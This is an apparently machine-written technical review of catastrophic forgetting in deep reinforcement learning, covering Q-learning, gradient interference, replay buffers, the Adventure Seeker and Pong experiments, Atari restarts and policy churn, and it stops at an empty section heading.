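# Catastrophic forgetting in deep reinforcement learning and the failures that ordinary evaluation misses

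## Background: how agents learn, forget and are tested

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of an earlier skill when a neural network trains on other data. Researchers have studied it since about 1990, at first in small networks that memorised lists of facts. In deep reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and the agent collects its own training data. Once the agent has learned to avoid a mistake, it rarely makes it again, so its new data contains few examples of that mistake. Further training on everything else can then weaken the agent's ability to avoid it. The usual test lets the agent play from the beginning and adds up its score, so the agent may never reach a situation that requires the lost skill.

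### Learning in a small game

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple game that illustrates most of the vocabulary. The board is a grid with a wall. The agent starts every episode (one complete play of the game) on the same square and has only three moves: right, right and up, or right and down. It earns a reward of +1 when it reaches the goal square.

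The *state* describes the game at a given moment, here the square the agent stands on, and the *action* is the move the agent makes. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, and most methods multiply later rewards by a factor γ, a little below 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a goal that the agent reaches on its next move adds the full 1 to the return, and a goal that it reaches on its third move adds 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

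A *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. On the square just left of the goal, the move "right" has a Q-value of 1. The other two moves have a Q-value of 0, because an agent that has gone past the goal cannot turn back. Good Q-values therefore give the agent a good policy, which is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

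The agent has to estimate these numbers from play. In Q-learning, a standard method, it makes a move, receives a reward r, lands in a new state s′, and computes a target:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The agent then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards y. In a game this small, it can keep its estimates in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and changing one entry doesn't affect the others. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) point out in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that an agent with such a table never forgets what it has learned about its environment, even as its policy changes.

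A table is impractical for a video game, where each state is a screen of pixels and few screens recur exactly. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes the screen as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Other methods train the network to output action probabilities directly. In both cases, the network uses the same weights for all states, so it can respond sensibly to new screens. Sharing weights also means that an update for one state can change the output for another, an effect known as *interference*.

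Most such agents also need a way to explore, and a common one is to take a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise the action they estimate to be best. Many of them store past steps in a *replay buffer*, from which training draws random batches. The buffer often holds only recent steps, dropping the oldest as new ones come in.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network saved at one moment in training. Witty and colleagues, for example, saved one of their agents after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million training actions; its training levelled off at about 50 million. A *training run* is one complete training from its own random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in that run. Runs with identical settings can end in different policies, so a finding from a single run may be due to chance.

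### Where the idea of catastrophic forgetting comes from

The first clear demonstrations of catastrophic forgetting came from research on networks as models of human memory. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on the 17 "ones" sums (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it had learned them thoroughly. They then trained it on the corresponding 17 "twos" sums and kept testing it on the ones. According to the review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more trials, and to zero by 15 trials.

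Some forgetting was to be expected, since people forget too, but its speed and completeness were surprising. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the old pairs faded fairly gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar exercise, and it lost the old pairs abruptly. The network could hold both lists, since it learned them readily when the training mixed the two, so the loss came from learning them in sequence.

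Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same result by training networks on items one after another and then testing what they retained. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones, and according to French this held for various types of network.

French attributes the forgetting to the network's shared weights, which also let it generalise. The network learns the ones sums by finding weights that answer them correctly. Training on the twos alone then moves the weights to values that suit the twos, and nothing in that training steers them towards values that would suit both. This is part of a wider difficulty called the stability–plasticity problem, which is that a learner has to take in new material without letting it disrupt the old.

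However, a wrong answer does not show how much a network has forgotten. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French also reviews, measured how long a network took to relearn old material. They often found that a network that no longer gave any correct answers could relearn them very quickly. Later work also found deeper losses. The difference may matter little to a deployed agent, because a skill that a little retraining would restore is still missing when the agent needs it.

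### What changes in reinforcement learning

Much of the literature uses the original picture, with tasks in place of lists. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that meet a series of tasks and defines catastrophic forgetting as worse performance on earlier tasks after learning new ones. A typical measure compares the agent's score on a task right after training on it with its score after the whole series.

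Catastrophic forgetting is easy to produce. *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that were trained on a small grid puzzle called SimpleCrossing until they solved it 80% of the time, then switched to an empty grid until their success rate on the puzzle fell to 10% or less. The agents lost and relearned the puzzle each time this cycle was repeated. In six training runs, the forgetting took longer as the cycles went on, while in others its timing stayed fairly regular. Newer designs still have the problem. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found forgetting between tasks in all three types of agent it tested, including one that learns a model of how its environment behaves.

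In all these cases, someone outside the agent switches the task. But when a reinforcement learner's policy changes, its training data change too, even if the rules of the game, the goal and the starting square stay fixed, because the policy determines where the agent goes and therefore what it records and trains on. In ordinary supervised learning, such as training a network to label photographs, somebody assembles the examples, and the network's answers don't influence which one comes next. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) attribute forgetting in reinforcement learning to shifts in states, actions, rewards and dynamics, which they describe as changes in the underlying environment. That account is too narrow, because changes in the agent's own policy also shift the data it learns from.

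In the grid example, the agent can reach the same square by a straight route or by a detour through the squares above, provided no wall is in the way. Early in training it tries both. If it then settles on the straight route, it visits the upper squares only when a random action sends it there, and the steps recorded there make up a shrinking part of the training data. This is harmless for an agent with a table. A network, however, keeps adjusting the weights that determine its answers for the upper squares, with hardly any examples from those squares to keep the answers right.

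So forgetting can occur within a single, unchanging task. Lipton and colleagues argue that it should be expected there, because states that a learned policy never visits eventually make up almost none of the training data, whether the agent trains on recent experience or on samples from its entire past. Experiments support this argument to a fair degree. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) found evidence that interference within one game limits agents' performance in most of the Atari games they tried. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an agent that had mastered Pong but, as training continued, repeatedly drifted back towards an action it had learned to avoid.

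Such cases have no task boundary, so there is no point at which to compare task scores before and after. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) therefore treats forgetting as a general property of learning updates, which includes forgetting at a change of task. This wider view fits reinforcement learning better, but it leaves open the practical question of which states to check for forgetting.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

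Witty and colleagues classify the states of a game by how an agent could end up in them. Let α be a probability close to zero.

- A state is *on-policy* if the agent meets it with probability greater than α when it follows its own policy from a normal start.
- A state is *off-policy* if some policy would meet it with probability greater than α from a normal start, but the agent's own policy does not.
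- A state is *unreachable* if it is a valid state of the game and no policy at all meets it with probability greater than α from a normal start.

A state is "valid" if the rules of the game determine what happens next from it. A screen of random pixels is not valid, and nobody would expect an agent to cope with one.

Every move in the grid goes to the right, so the squares the agent can reach fan out from its starting square. No policy can reach the upper left corner, the lower left corner, or the lower left corner of the area beyond the wall. However, if an experimenter placed the agent in the upper left corner, it could still reach the goal. The squares on the agent's usual route are on-policy, and the other reachable squares are off-policy.

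A state that the agent has stopped visiting is off-policy but still reachable, however long ago the last visit was. Reachability depends on the game and its starting positions, while whether a state is on-policy depends on the agent's current policy and can change when that policy does. In the example, the upper square was on-policy while the agent used both routes, and became off-policy when the agent stopped taking the route through it.

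The agent has never trained in an unreachable state, so a bad move there may show only that it failed to generalise. A bad move in an off-policy state has at least two possible explanations. The agent may never have learned what to do, or it may have learned and then lost the ability. Witty and colleagues note that an outside evaluator may not have the training record, and so may not know whether the agent visited a given off-policy state during training. The final network alone cannot show which explanation is correct. If an earlier checkpoint acted well in the same state, the agent has since got worse there, but the cause still needs separate proof.

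The threshold α is needed because exploration gives a small probability to states that the agent's policy would never visit. Suppose the policy is to go right from every square, and that during training the agent takes one of the three moves at random with probability ε = 0.1. Each of the two wrong moves then has a probability of 1 in 30. A square that the agent can reach only by going up three times in a row from the start will turn up about once in 27,000 episodes. Such rare visits give the network very little to train on, and the finished agent will never see the square if it acts without random moves.

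*Off-trajectory state* here means any state outside the agent's usual trajectories, whether off-policy or unreachable. Witty and colleagues tested trained agents in both kinds in the video game Amidar. They also observe that much of the field tests agents only in on-policy states, which they call the weakest test of whether an agent has learned something general.

### Rollouts and recorded data

*Rollout evaluation* runs the agent from normal starting states and records its return or its failures, so the agent's own actions determine which states it reaches. *Offline evaluation* scores a policy on existing data, often gathered under a different policy, without running it. For example, *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes a company that uses an old recommendation policy's logs to estimate how well a new one would do before any customer sees it.

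Some evaluation terms are easy to misread. "Off-policy evaluation" commonly means scoring one policy on another's data, and does not imply that anyone has tested the agent in its off-policy states. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use simulators, calls the result of a rollout an "offline return" because the agent is not learning while it plays. The same paper notes that rollouts usually switch exploration off and so tend to report higher scores than the agent earns during training. Switching exploration off also removes random moves that might have taken the agent to unfamiliar states. A *latent failure* is bad behaviour in a state that the tests in use do not visit, and an agent with an excellent score can still have one.

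## How an agent forgets states it no longer visits

Lipton and colleagues designed a very small game, Adventure Seeker, to show how an agent can repeat a mistake it had already learned to avoid.

### The forgetting cycle in Adventure Seeker

The player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The state is the player's position, a number between 0 and 1, and each episode starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. On every turn the agent moves the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward on each turn equals the position, so the agent earns more when the player is higher up the hill. If the position goes above 1 or below 0, the player falls off the hill and the episode ends.

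A good policy is to go right when below some threshold and left when above it, which lets the agent stay high on the hill and keep collecting rewards. An agent that starts in the middle of the hill and always goes right falls off after about 50 turns, with roughly 37 points.

Lipton and colleagues trained a DQN with one hidden layer of 128 units on this game. It quickly learned a good policy and avoided the edge. As training continued, it collapsed to a policy of moving right from every position, and so it went on falling off the hill from time to time. Their explanation is a cycle:

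1. The agent goes too far right and falls. A fall ends the episode, so the target for "right" near the edge contains no future reward, while the target for "left" contains all the reward still to come.
2. Training lowers the Q-value of "right" near the edge until "left" has the higher value there. The agent now turns back in time.
3. Falls become rare. The new data consists almost entirely of steps on the safe part of the hill, where going right usually leads to more reward.
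4. Training on the safe steps raises the Q-value of "right" near the edge as well, and there are too few examples of falls to bring it down again.
5. Once "right" has the higher value near the edge, the agent goes over it. The new falls enter the training data, and the cycle starts again.

The published results include counts of falls and reward per episode but not Q-values near the edge, so the loss of a correct estimate is inferred from the agent's behaviour. The inference is plausible because such a loss is expected from the way a network updates its weights.

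### How one update changes the value of another state

The Q-values of a network depend on a long list of weights, θ. The *gradient* ∇Q(s, a) is a list of the same length. For each weight, it gives the rate at which Q(s, a) changes when that weight changes slightly. The *temporal-difference error*, δ = y − Q(s, a), is the gap between the target y and the current estimate. With a learning rate η, one Q-learning update at (s, a) changes the weights by

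Δθ = η · δ · ∇Q(s, a)

Now take any other pair of state and action, (u, b), that played no part in this update. To find the change in its Q-value, multiply the change in each weight by the effect of that weight on Q(u, b), and add up the results. This sum is a dot product:

ΔQ(u, b) ≈ ∇Q(u, b) · Δθ = η · δ · [∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(u, b)]

The change at the untrained pair is thus the learning rate times the temporal-difference error times the dot product of the two gradients. This first-order approximation leaves out terms that become negligible when the weights change little. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derive the same expression and a similar one for networks that output actions directly. They call changes in a network's output on data outside the training batch *churn*.

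The dot product is large and positive when the two Q-values depend on the same weights in the same way, so raising one also raises the other. This is likely near the edge in Adventure Seeker, since positions 0.95 and 0.99 are almost identical inputs to a network. If the dot product is negative, raising one value lowers the other. If it is zero, the update has no first-order effect on the second pair.

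A lookup table doesn't forget, because each entry is its own weight. The gradient of Q(s, a) is 1 for its own entry and 0 for every other, so the gradients of two different entries always have a dot product of zero, and updating one entry leaves the other unchanged.

*Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows the difference with two unconnected rooms, each a 20-by-20 grid. In one room the agent should head for the bottom right corner, and in the other for the top left. The agent's input includes the room number, so it can tell the rooms apart. A third of the way through training, the experimenters moved the agent permanently from room one to room two. A DQN's performance in room one then collapsed. An agent that used tile coding, a fixed set of hand-built features, kept its performance in room one while it learned room two. The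 two rooms shared no features, so the dot product between their feature vectors was zero, as in a table.

### A worked example with two states

A network with only two weights is enough to reproduce the loss. Let A be a safe position on the hill and B a position at the edge, and let the Q-values of "right" be

Q(A, right) = w₁

Q(B, right) = 0.6 w₁ + 0.8 w₂

The gradients are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their dot product is 0.6. The formula is exact here because the Q-values are linear in the weights.

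Suppose the correct value of "right" is 2 at A and −1 at B, where it leads to a fall that loses the agent one point. The value of "left" at B is 0, and the agent stores it in separate weights that stay fixed. After some early falls, the agent has w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −1.25, which give Q(B, right) its correct value of −1. The agent therefore turns left at B, and from now on it trains only on A, where it still has something to learn. The learning rate is 0.5.

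| Updates at A | Error δ before the update | Q(A, right) | Q(B, right) in the network | Q(B, right) in a table | The network's choice at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | −1 | −1 | left |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.4 | −1 | left |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.1 | −1 | left |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 | +0.05 | −1 | right |

The first update raises Q(A, right) by 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 and Q(B, right) by 0.5 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.6. After the third update, "right" has a higher value at B than "left", so the agent will walk off the edge the next time it reaches B. All three updates improved the estimate at A without using any information about B.

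The network is large enough to represent both values correctly, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −2.75. But w₂ has no effect on Q(A, right), so training on A alone never changes w₂. A single example from B after the first update would have helped. The error at B is then −1 − (−0.4) = −0.6, and one update on that example moves Q(B, right) from −0.4 back to −0.7. Alternating between A and B would eventually make both values correct.

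In this example the damage stops once the agent has learned the value of A, because the error δ is then zero. In a real agent, errors rarely disappear, because outcomes vary by chance, as they do on every turn of Adventure Seeker, and the targets depend on Q-values that are still changing.

### How the old examples thin out

A replay buffer is supposed to supply the missing examples from B. How long it can do so depends on its size.

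Once an agent has gone a million steps without falling, a buffer that holds only the latest million steps contains no example of a fall until the agent falls again. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a simulated car that learned four kinds of parking in turn, for 500,000 steps each. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which had a buffer of a million steps, kept its skill at the first task, perpendicular parking, until about step 1.25 million. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which discards its data after each round of updates, lost the skill right after the first change of task.

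By step 1.25 million, SAC's buffer would have held everything since step 250,000, so about a quarter of it still came from perpendicular parking. The skill had therefore begun to fade well before the buffer lost its last examples of it. Here the experimenters changed the task, while in Adventure Seeker the agent's own policy changes what goes into the buffer. In both cases, new steps push out old ones.

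A buffer that never discards data keeps the old examples, but they make up a shrinking share of it as new data arrives. Suppose an agent records 1,000 bad transitions (steps that lead to the bad outcome) early in training and none after that. Each update draws a random batch of 32 steps from the whole buffer.

| Steps in the buffer | Share of bad transitions | Average number per batch of 32 | One bad transition about every |
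|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.32 | 3 updates |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.032 | 31 updates |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 0.0032 | 312 updates |

Whether having fewer examples from the edge does harm depends on the other updates. If those updates no longer push the value at the edge in the wrong direction, an occasional example is enough. If they keep pushing at a steady rate, the examples have to cancel that push. The correction from one example is proportional to the error at that state, so when the examples become a hundred times rarer, the error has to grow about a hundredfold before the corrections balance the push. The agent may well have switched to the wrong action long before then.

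Lipton and colleagues tried to offset the scarcity of catastrophic states by sampling them more often, but found no improvement over an ordinary DQN. They give few details, so the result is hard to weigh, but it suggests that replaying more examples of the catastrophe itself is not enough. One possible reason is that the decisive mistake often comes earlier. In Cart-Pole, the other small game in their paper, they observed that five moves before a failure it was already too late to correct course. Replaying the final step restores the value of that step, but the lower value then has to spread back to earlier states, and examples of those may have become scarce too.

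### Cart-Pole, and why a large penalty is not a cure

In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen. It can fail in four ways, since the pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either end.

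The DQN in the Cart-Pole experiment settled into a constant rate of failures per turn, although a perfect policy never drops the pole. Every safe step in Cart-Pole earns the same reward, so these failures are not limited to environments like Adventure Seeker, where the reward rises all the way to the edge and encourages the agent to approach it. However, a constant failure rate is weaker evidence of forgetting than the collapse in Adventure Seeker, because the agent may never have learned to balance the pole properly.

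Lipton and colleagues argue that a larger penalty for failure doesn't stop the agent from forgetting, because the network learns about the penalty only from examples of failure. Once those examples have left the buffer, no target includes the penalty, however large it is. They don't test this argument with an experiment that varies the penalty. Their remedy is a learned penalty on states that come shortly before a catastrophe, which relies on a separate store of dangerous states that the agent keeps.

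In the two-state example, a larger penalty keeps Q(B, right) negative but doesn't prevent forgetting. Suppose the penalty for a fall is 100 points instead of one, and the agent starts with both weights at zero and learns about the fall first. Training on B alone lowers Q(B, right) to −100 and also lowers Q(A, right) to −60. Training on A then raises Q(A, right) to its correct value of 2, which raises Q(B, right) by 0.6 × 62, to −62.8. More than a third of the learned penalty has disappeared, although the agent has learned nothing new about falling.

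What remains would still keep this agent away from the edge. A large penalty can therefore help by leaving a wide margin. But the margin survives here only because w₂ affects B and not A. In a real network, a dangerous state shares its weights with many ordinary states. If training on the ordinary states determines every weight that affects Q(B, right), it also determines Q(B, right), however large the old penalty was.

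### How much interference trained agents show

Training a large network on one batch also changes its outputs for states outside that batch. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), as cited by Tang and Berseth, found that a single update to DoubleDQN, a common variant of DQN, changed the agent's preferred action in about 10% of the states in the replay buffer. The effect was similar in size in an agent with three times as many weights, a memory of earlier inputs and batches 80 times as large.

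Training on one batch can change a network's outputs for states outside that batch, an effect called churn. Later batches can correct these changes for states still in the buffer, but not for states that have dropped out of the data. Tang and Berseth found that churn accumulated as DoubleDQN made more updates in small versions of Atari games, and they also found churn in PPO, SAC and TD3 on simulated robots. PPO limits how far an update can move the action probabilities, but only for states in the current batch, so the probabilities can move further in other states. Larger PPO networks showed more churn than small ones.

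A change in output can help as well as harm. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) stresses that an update can interfere only relative to some objective, and that the same mechanism produces useful generalisation when the change improves that objective. In the two-state example, raising the value at B would have helped if B had been safe.

Liu and colleagues measured interference by checking whether each update increased the squared temporal-difference error on a varied sample of stored steps. They trained 720 agents with different buffer and network sizes on Cart-Pole and on Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up from a resting position to reach a goal. Half of the agents used a *target network*, a copy of the network that is frozen for a while to keep the targets fixed. Among these agents, more interference correlated strongly with larger drops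 from the agent's best earlier performance. Target networks reduced interference, while larger hidden layers tended to increase it.

This supports the view that interference harms agents within a single task, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Liu and colleagues note that they did not carefully control for exploration or the buffer's contents, and that their plots suggest the drops also had other causes. Their measure also averages over many stored steps, so forgetting one rarely visited state would hardly affect it.

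Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), however, argue in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* that agents of this kind tend to have too little overlap between states, so they memorise instead of generalising. In three Atari games, they measured how an update at one step changed the error on steps up to 30 moves before or after it. The effect was less than a tenth as large as when a similar network learned from fixed targets. If updates at one state have little effect on others, one might expect little forgetting.

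However, the two findings are compatible. An average over neighbouring states can be close to zero because helpful and harmful changes cancel. A small change in Q-values can also switch the preferred action when two actions have nearly equal values. Finally, the Atari measurement covers states the agent visited moments before or after, while forgetting concerns states it left long ago.

The overlap between states can also grow during training. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) analysed agents that learned a series of tasks, with experiments in 24 environments. As training went on, the gradients for different inputs became more alike and churn became worse. By the interference formula, updates for current states should then affect all other states more strongly.

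More recent work has looked at *policy-gradient* agents, which adjust their action probabilities directly. The closest match to forgetting in unvisited states comes from *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), which deals with environments where some actions are invalid in some states. When the agent learns to avoid an invalid action in the states it visits, shared features also lower that action's probability in states it has not visited, including those where the action is valid and useful. According to the paper's analysis, the probability there falls exponentially. The action could therefore become very unlikely before the agent first reaches a state where it needs it. This would be a failure to learn rather than forgetting, but the cause is the same.

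*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) found a similar effect in a language model, Llama 3.2-3B, that learned to shop on a simulated website. When training made an unsuccessful sequence of actions less likely, it also made a successful sequence less likely if the network represented the two similarly. This interference was markedly stronger just before the agent's behaviour became erratic.

These studies use gradients to explain the damage, but predicting it from gradients has proved harder, at least in language models. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) compared the whole-model gradients for mathematics and question answering during joint training. The gradients stayed almost perpendicular throughout, so their dot product was near zero, yet the model later got worse at mathematics. The conflict may be limited to a small part of the network, so that summing over all the weights hides it.

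*One Step, One Lead* (2026) tested the prediction by comparing gradient measures with the harm that training on chat did to performance on held-out mathematics problems, across 32 repetitions from the same starting model. The correlations were weak, at −0.19 for a measure of the whole model and −0.22 for one taken module by module. A different measure, which tracked token-level changes, had a correlation of 0.40, though with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.69.

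The formula describes one small step, but a skill is usually lost over thousands of steps, during which the gradients change. It is also hard to predict which skills are most at risk. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the relationship between forgetting and task similarity has not yet been quantified in reinforcement learning. For now, comparing an agent's output in a given state before and after training is a more dependable way to find out whether training has damaged its behaviour there.

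## Telling forgetting apart from other causes of relapse

An agent can repeat an old mistake for reasons other than forgetting. It may have taken a random action. Its learning may be unstable, so that its preferred action keeps changing even in states it visits often. Or its network may have lost the ability to learn and can no longer correct its errors. To show that a relapse is forgetting, a researcher needs evidence that the agent once acted well in that state and that training on other data removed the skill.

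### The Pong test

William Saunders and colleagues tested the first of these alternatives, random action, in *Trial without Error*. They added a rule to the video game Pong: the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. Ordinary Pong gives a player no reason to avoid that area, so the agent could learn the rule only from a penalty. A separate program replaced each forbidden move with a safe one and penalized the agent. Since the program blocked these moves, the researchers counted the agent's attempts.

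The agent used A3C, a policy-gradient method, and drew each action at random according to the network's probabilities. After mastering the game, it still attempted the forbidden move about once in 100 episodes, possibly because the network still gave that move a small probability. To test this, the researchers ran the agent with learning on or off, and with actions either drawn at random (stochastic) or always the most probable one (deterministic).

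| Learning | Choice of action | Attempts per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Stochastic | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| On | Deterministic | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Off | Stochastic | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Off | Deterministic | 0 | 0 |

Random draws explain some of the attempts, since the stochastic agent still made about one every 330 episodes with learning off. But they are not the main cause, because attempts rose from about one in 83 episodes to one in 13 when the researchers removed the random draws and left learning on. Attempts may have risen because a stochastic agent tries the forbidden move while its probability is still modest, and the penalty then lowers that probability. A deterministic agent gets no such correction until the move has become its most probable action, and from then on it chooses the move every time.

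Saunders and colleagues also tracked the probability that the regular, stochastic agent assigned to the forbidden move. After the agent had mastered Pong, this probability kept varying between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

A checkpoint saved at a low point would therefore pass any practical number of test games, while another from the same training run might fail within a few. The perfect result in the last row of the table applies only to a frozen network. That may be enough for someone who deploys that network without further training, at least for the states that the test covered. It is weak evidence about an agent that keeps learning, and testing such an agent requires statistics over many checkpoints.

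The researchers take the results as strong evidence of catastrophic forgetting. The results do show that continued learning causes most of the attempts, but a learning rate of zero stops all weight changes, including those from noisy updates or unstable value estimates. It also fixes the policy, and so the kind of data the agent collects. Several kinds of drift could therefore have produced the same results.

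A more specific experiment would leave learning on and change only the data, for example by steadily mixing old examples of penalised moves into the training. If the probability of those moves then stayed low, missing examples would be the likely cause of the relapse. If it still rose, the result would be harder to interpret, because Lipton and colleagues saw no improvement from replaying catastrophic states more often in agents whose relapses they attributed to forgetting. Plotting the probability against the time since the last penalty would also help. If the agent is forgetting, the probability should rise gradually while penalties are absent and drop after a new one.

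### Decay when the source of data stays fixed

Learning can also ruin a good policy when the source of the data does not change. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained an agent on Atari games for part of its usual training time and then split it into two copies with identical weights. One copy stopped learning but kept playing to generate data. The other trained only on that data and played only when the researchers tested it.

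The learning copy began with a good policy and trained on data from that same policy, but its score fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Comparing performance with learning on and off would give much the same result as in Pong, even though here the policy that produced the data never changed.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the decline to bad actions, which rarely appear in a good policy's data. The network's value estimates for those actions can drift upwards until a bad action looks best. An agent that plays for itself would then try that action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but the learning copy never received that feedback. In a related experiment, the gap between the two agents shrank substantially when 10–20% of the learning copy's training data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%.

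This is close to forgetting, since the network loses correct estimates for actions missing from its data. It also shows that gaps in the data can have causes other than changes in the agent's behavior.

In Q-learning, the targets depend on the network's own estimates, so errors can reinforce themselves. The researchers used the same setup to test whether this feedback is necessary for the collapse. They removed it by training the learning copy on the returns that had actually followed each action, and the resulting policy did just as badly. The collapse therefore does not require the feedback, though the feedback made overestimates larger in other experiments.

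### The Atari restart experiment

Fedus and colleagues instead let learning continue but kept two parts of a game from interfering with each other. They waited until an agent's score stopped improving, then trained a second agent of the same design, which began every episode at the point the first had reached and trained only on what came after. Each agent had its own weights, so nothing the second one learned could damage the first one's play in the earlier part of the game.

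Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms and obstacles with rare rewards. A Rainbow agent (an extended version of DQN) with a bonus for exploring plateaued at 6,600 points. The restarted agent continued from there and reached a maximum of 14,500. Neither longer training nor a larger network got the original agent past 6,600. Its replay buffer already contained steps from beyond that point, so a failure to explore does not explain the plateau.

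To repeat the test across the Atari games, the researchers took an episode from the first agent's buffer and restarted from the earliest state with the highest score. They used Rainbow without the exploration bonus, and also plain DQN.

| Agent | Median change in score |
|---|---|
| Rainbow, restarted from one state | +25.0% |
| Rainbow, restarted from a set of states | +11.9% |
| DQN, restarted from one state | +17% |
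| Rainbow, original agent trained twice as long | +3.3% |
| Rainbow, original agent with twice the network capacity | +7.4% |

With a single restart point, scores improved in 75.0% of games for Rainbow and 73.8% for DQN. The figure for the larger network is uncertain, because a caption in the paper's appendix reports no median improvement. Either way, the larger network improved scores much less than restarting did.

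The experiment also helps rule out the possibility that the first agent's network had lost its ability to learn. If it had, a copy with the same weights should have stayed stuck too, and only a network with random weights should have made progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, both kinds of restarted agent quickly passed the plateau. Across all the games, Rainbow did slightly better with the old weights, and DQN did slightly better with random ones.

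There are two reasons to treat the 25% with some caution. The restarted agent begins at the best point of a recorded episode, which may be above the first agent's average score. It also spends all its training time from there on, whereas the first agent replays the opening in every episode. Doubling the first agent's training time may therefore not give it as much practice beyond that point.

Moreover, the first agent could not learn the later part of the game without harming its play in the earlier part, which is different from relapsing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that interference within one game can be strong enough to matter, but it does not show what caused any particular relapse.

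Fedus and colleagues also measured the interference more directly. They divided games into segments by score, trained Rainbow on one segment and measured how its prediction errors changed in the others. They froze the target network during these measurements, so moving targets could not explain the changes. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in all the others. In Breakout, training on later segments harmed predictions in earlier ones more than the other way around.

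In Pong, by contrast, training on one segment generally reduced errors elsewhere, and the restarted agents made no significant progress. These results seem to conflict with the relapses in the Pong test, but the two studies used different types of agent, and the forbidden zone is not part of ordinary Pong. The average error over much of the game can also fall while one bad move near the bottom of the screen becomes more likely.

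### Policy churn

An agent's preferred actions also change constantly during normal training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Tom Schaul and colleagues measure the change between an old policy π and a new policy π′ in a state s as

W(π, π′ | s) = ½ · Σ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|

The sum runs over all actions a. If the agent always takes its preferred action, W is 1 when that action has changed and 0 otherwise, so the average of W over many states is the share of states in which the preferred action has changed. In the Pong test, a rise in the forbidden move's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 0.3 would give a W of at least 0.3 in that state.

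One DoubleDQN update changes the preferred action in roughly 10% of states, which is far more than practitioners expected. When the researchers asked more than 50 of them how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000. This churn also continues after learning has levelled off. Late in training on ordinary Pong, when the score was stable and arguably optimal, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states, or about once every 20 updates for the average state.

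An agent's score can stay stable even when its actions change, because many choices in a game have no consequences or because different routes lead to the same result. A changed action is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, and even a harmful change may disappear a few updates later.

Churn and forgetting differ in how long the bad action lasts and where it occurs. Churn makes actions flip back and forth, including in states that the agent trains on regularly. Forgetting should produce errors in states or actions that have become rare in the data, and these errors should persist until new examples arrive. A researcher could check this by saving the network every few updates and testing it on two fixed sets of states, one that the agent still visits and one that it has stopped visiting. The range reported from the Pong test is not enough to tell churn from forgetting, because it does not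 show how long each rise in the probability lasted.

Churn also occurs without a shift in the data. Schaul and colleagues continued training DoubleDQN on data from a frozen policy, and churn stayed high, even when they also replaced the moving targets with observed returns. It dropped sharply only when they restricted learning to a linear function on top of frozen layers. So if restoring old examples to the training data stops a relapse, churn alone is a poor explanation for it.

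In practice, churn and forgetting overlap, since both come from interference, and small changes that no later example corrects can add up to forgetting. But churn can also help an agent recover a skill. In many Atari games, DoubleDQN learned well without random exploration because its changing preferences led it to try different actions. Performance often collapsed when most of the churn was also removed from the policy that chose the actions. Churn can therefore lead an agent that has stopped taking random actions to try a forbidden move, receive the penalty, and relearn to avoid it.

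### Loss of plasticity

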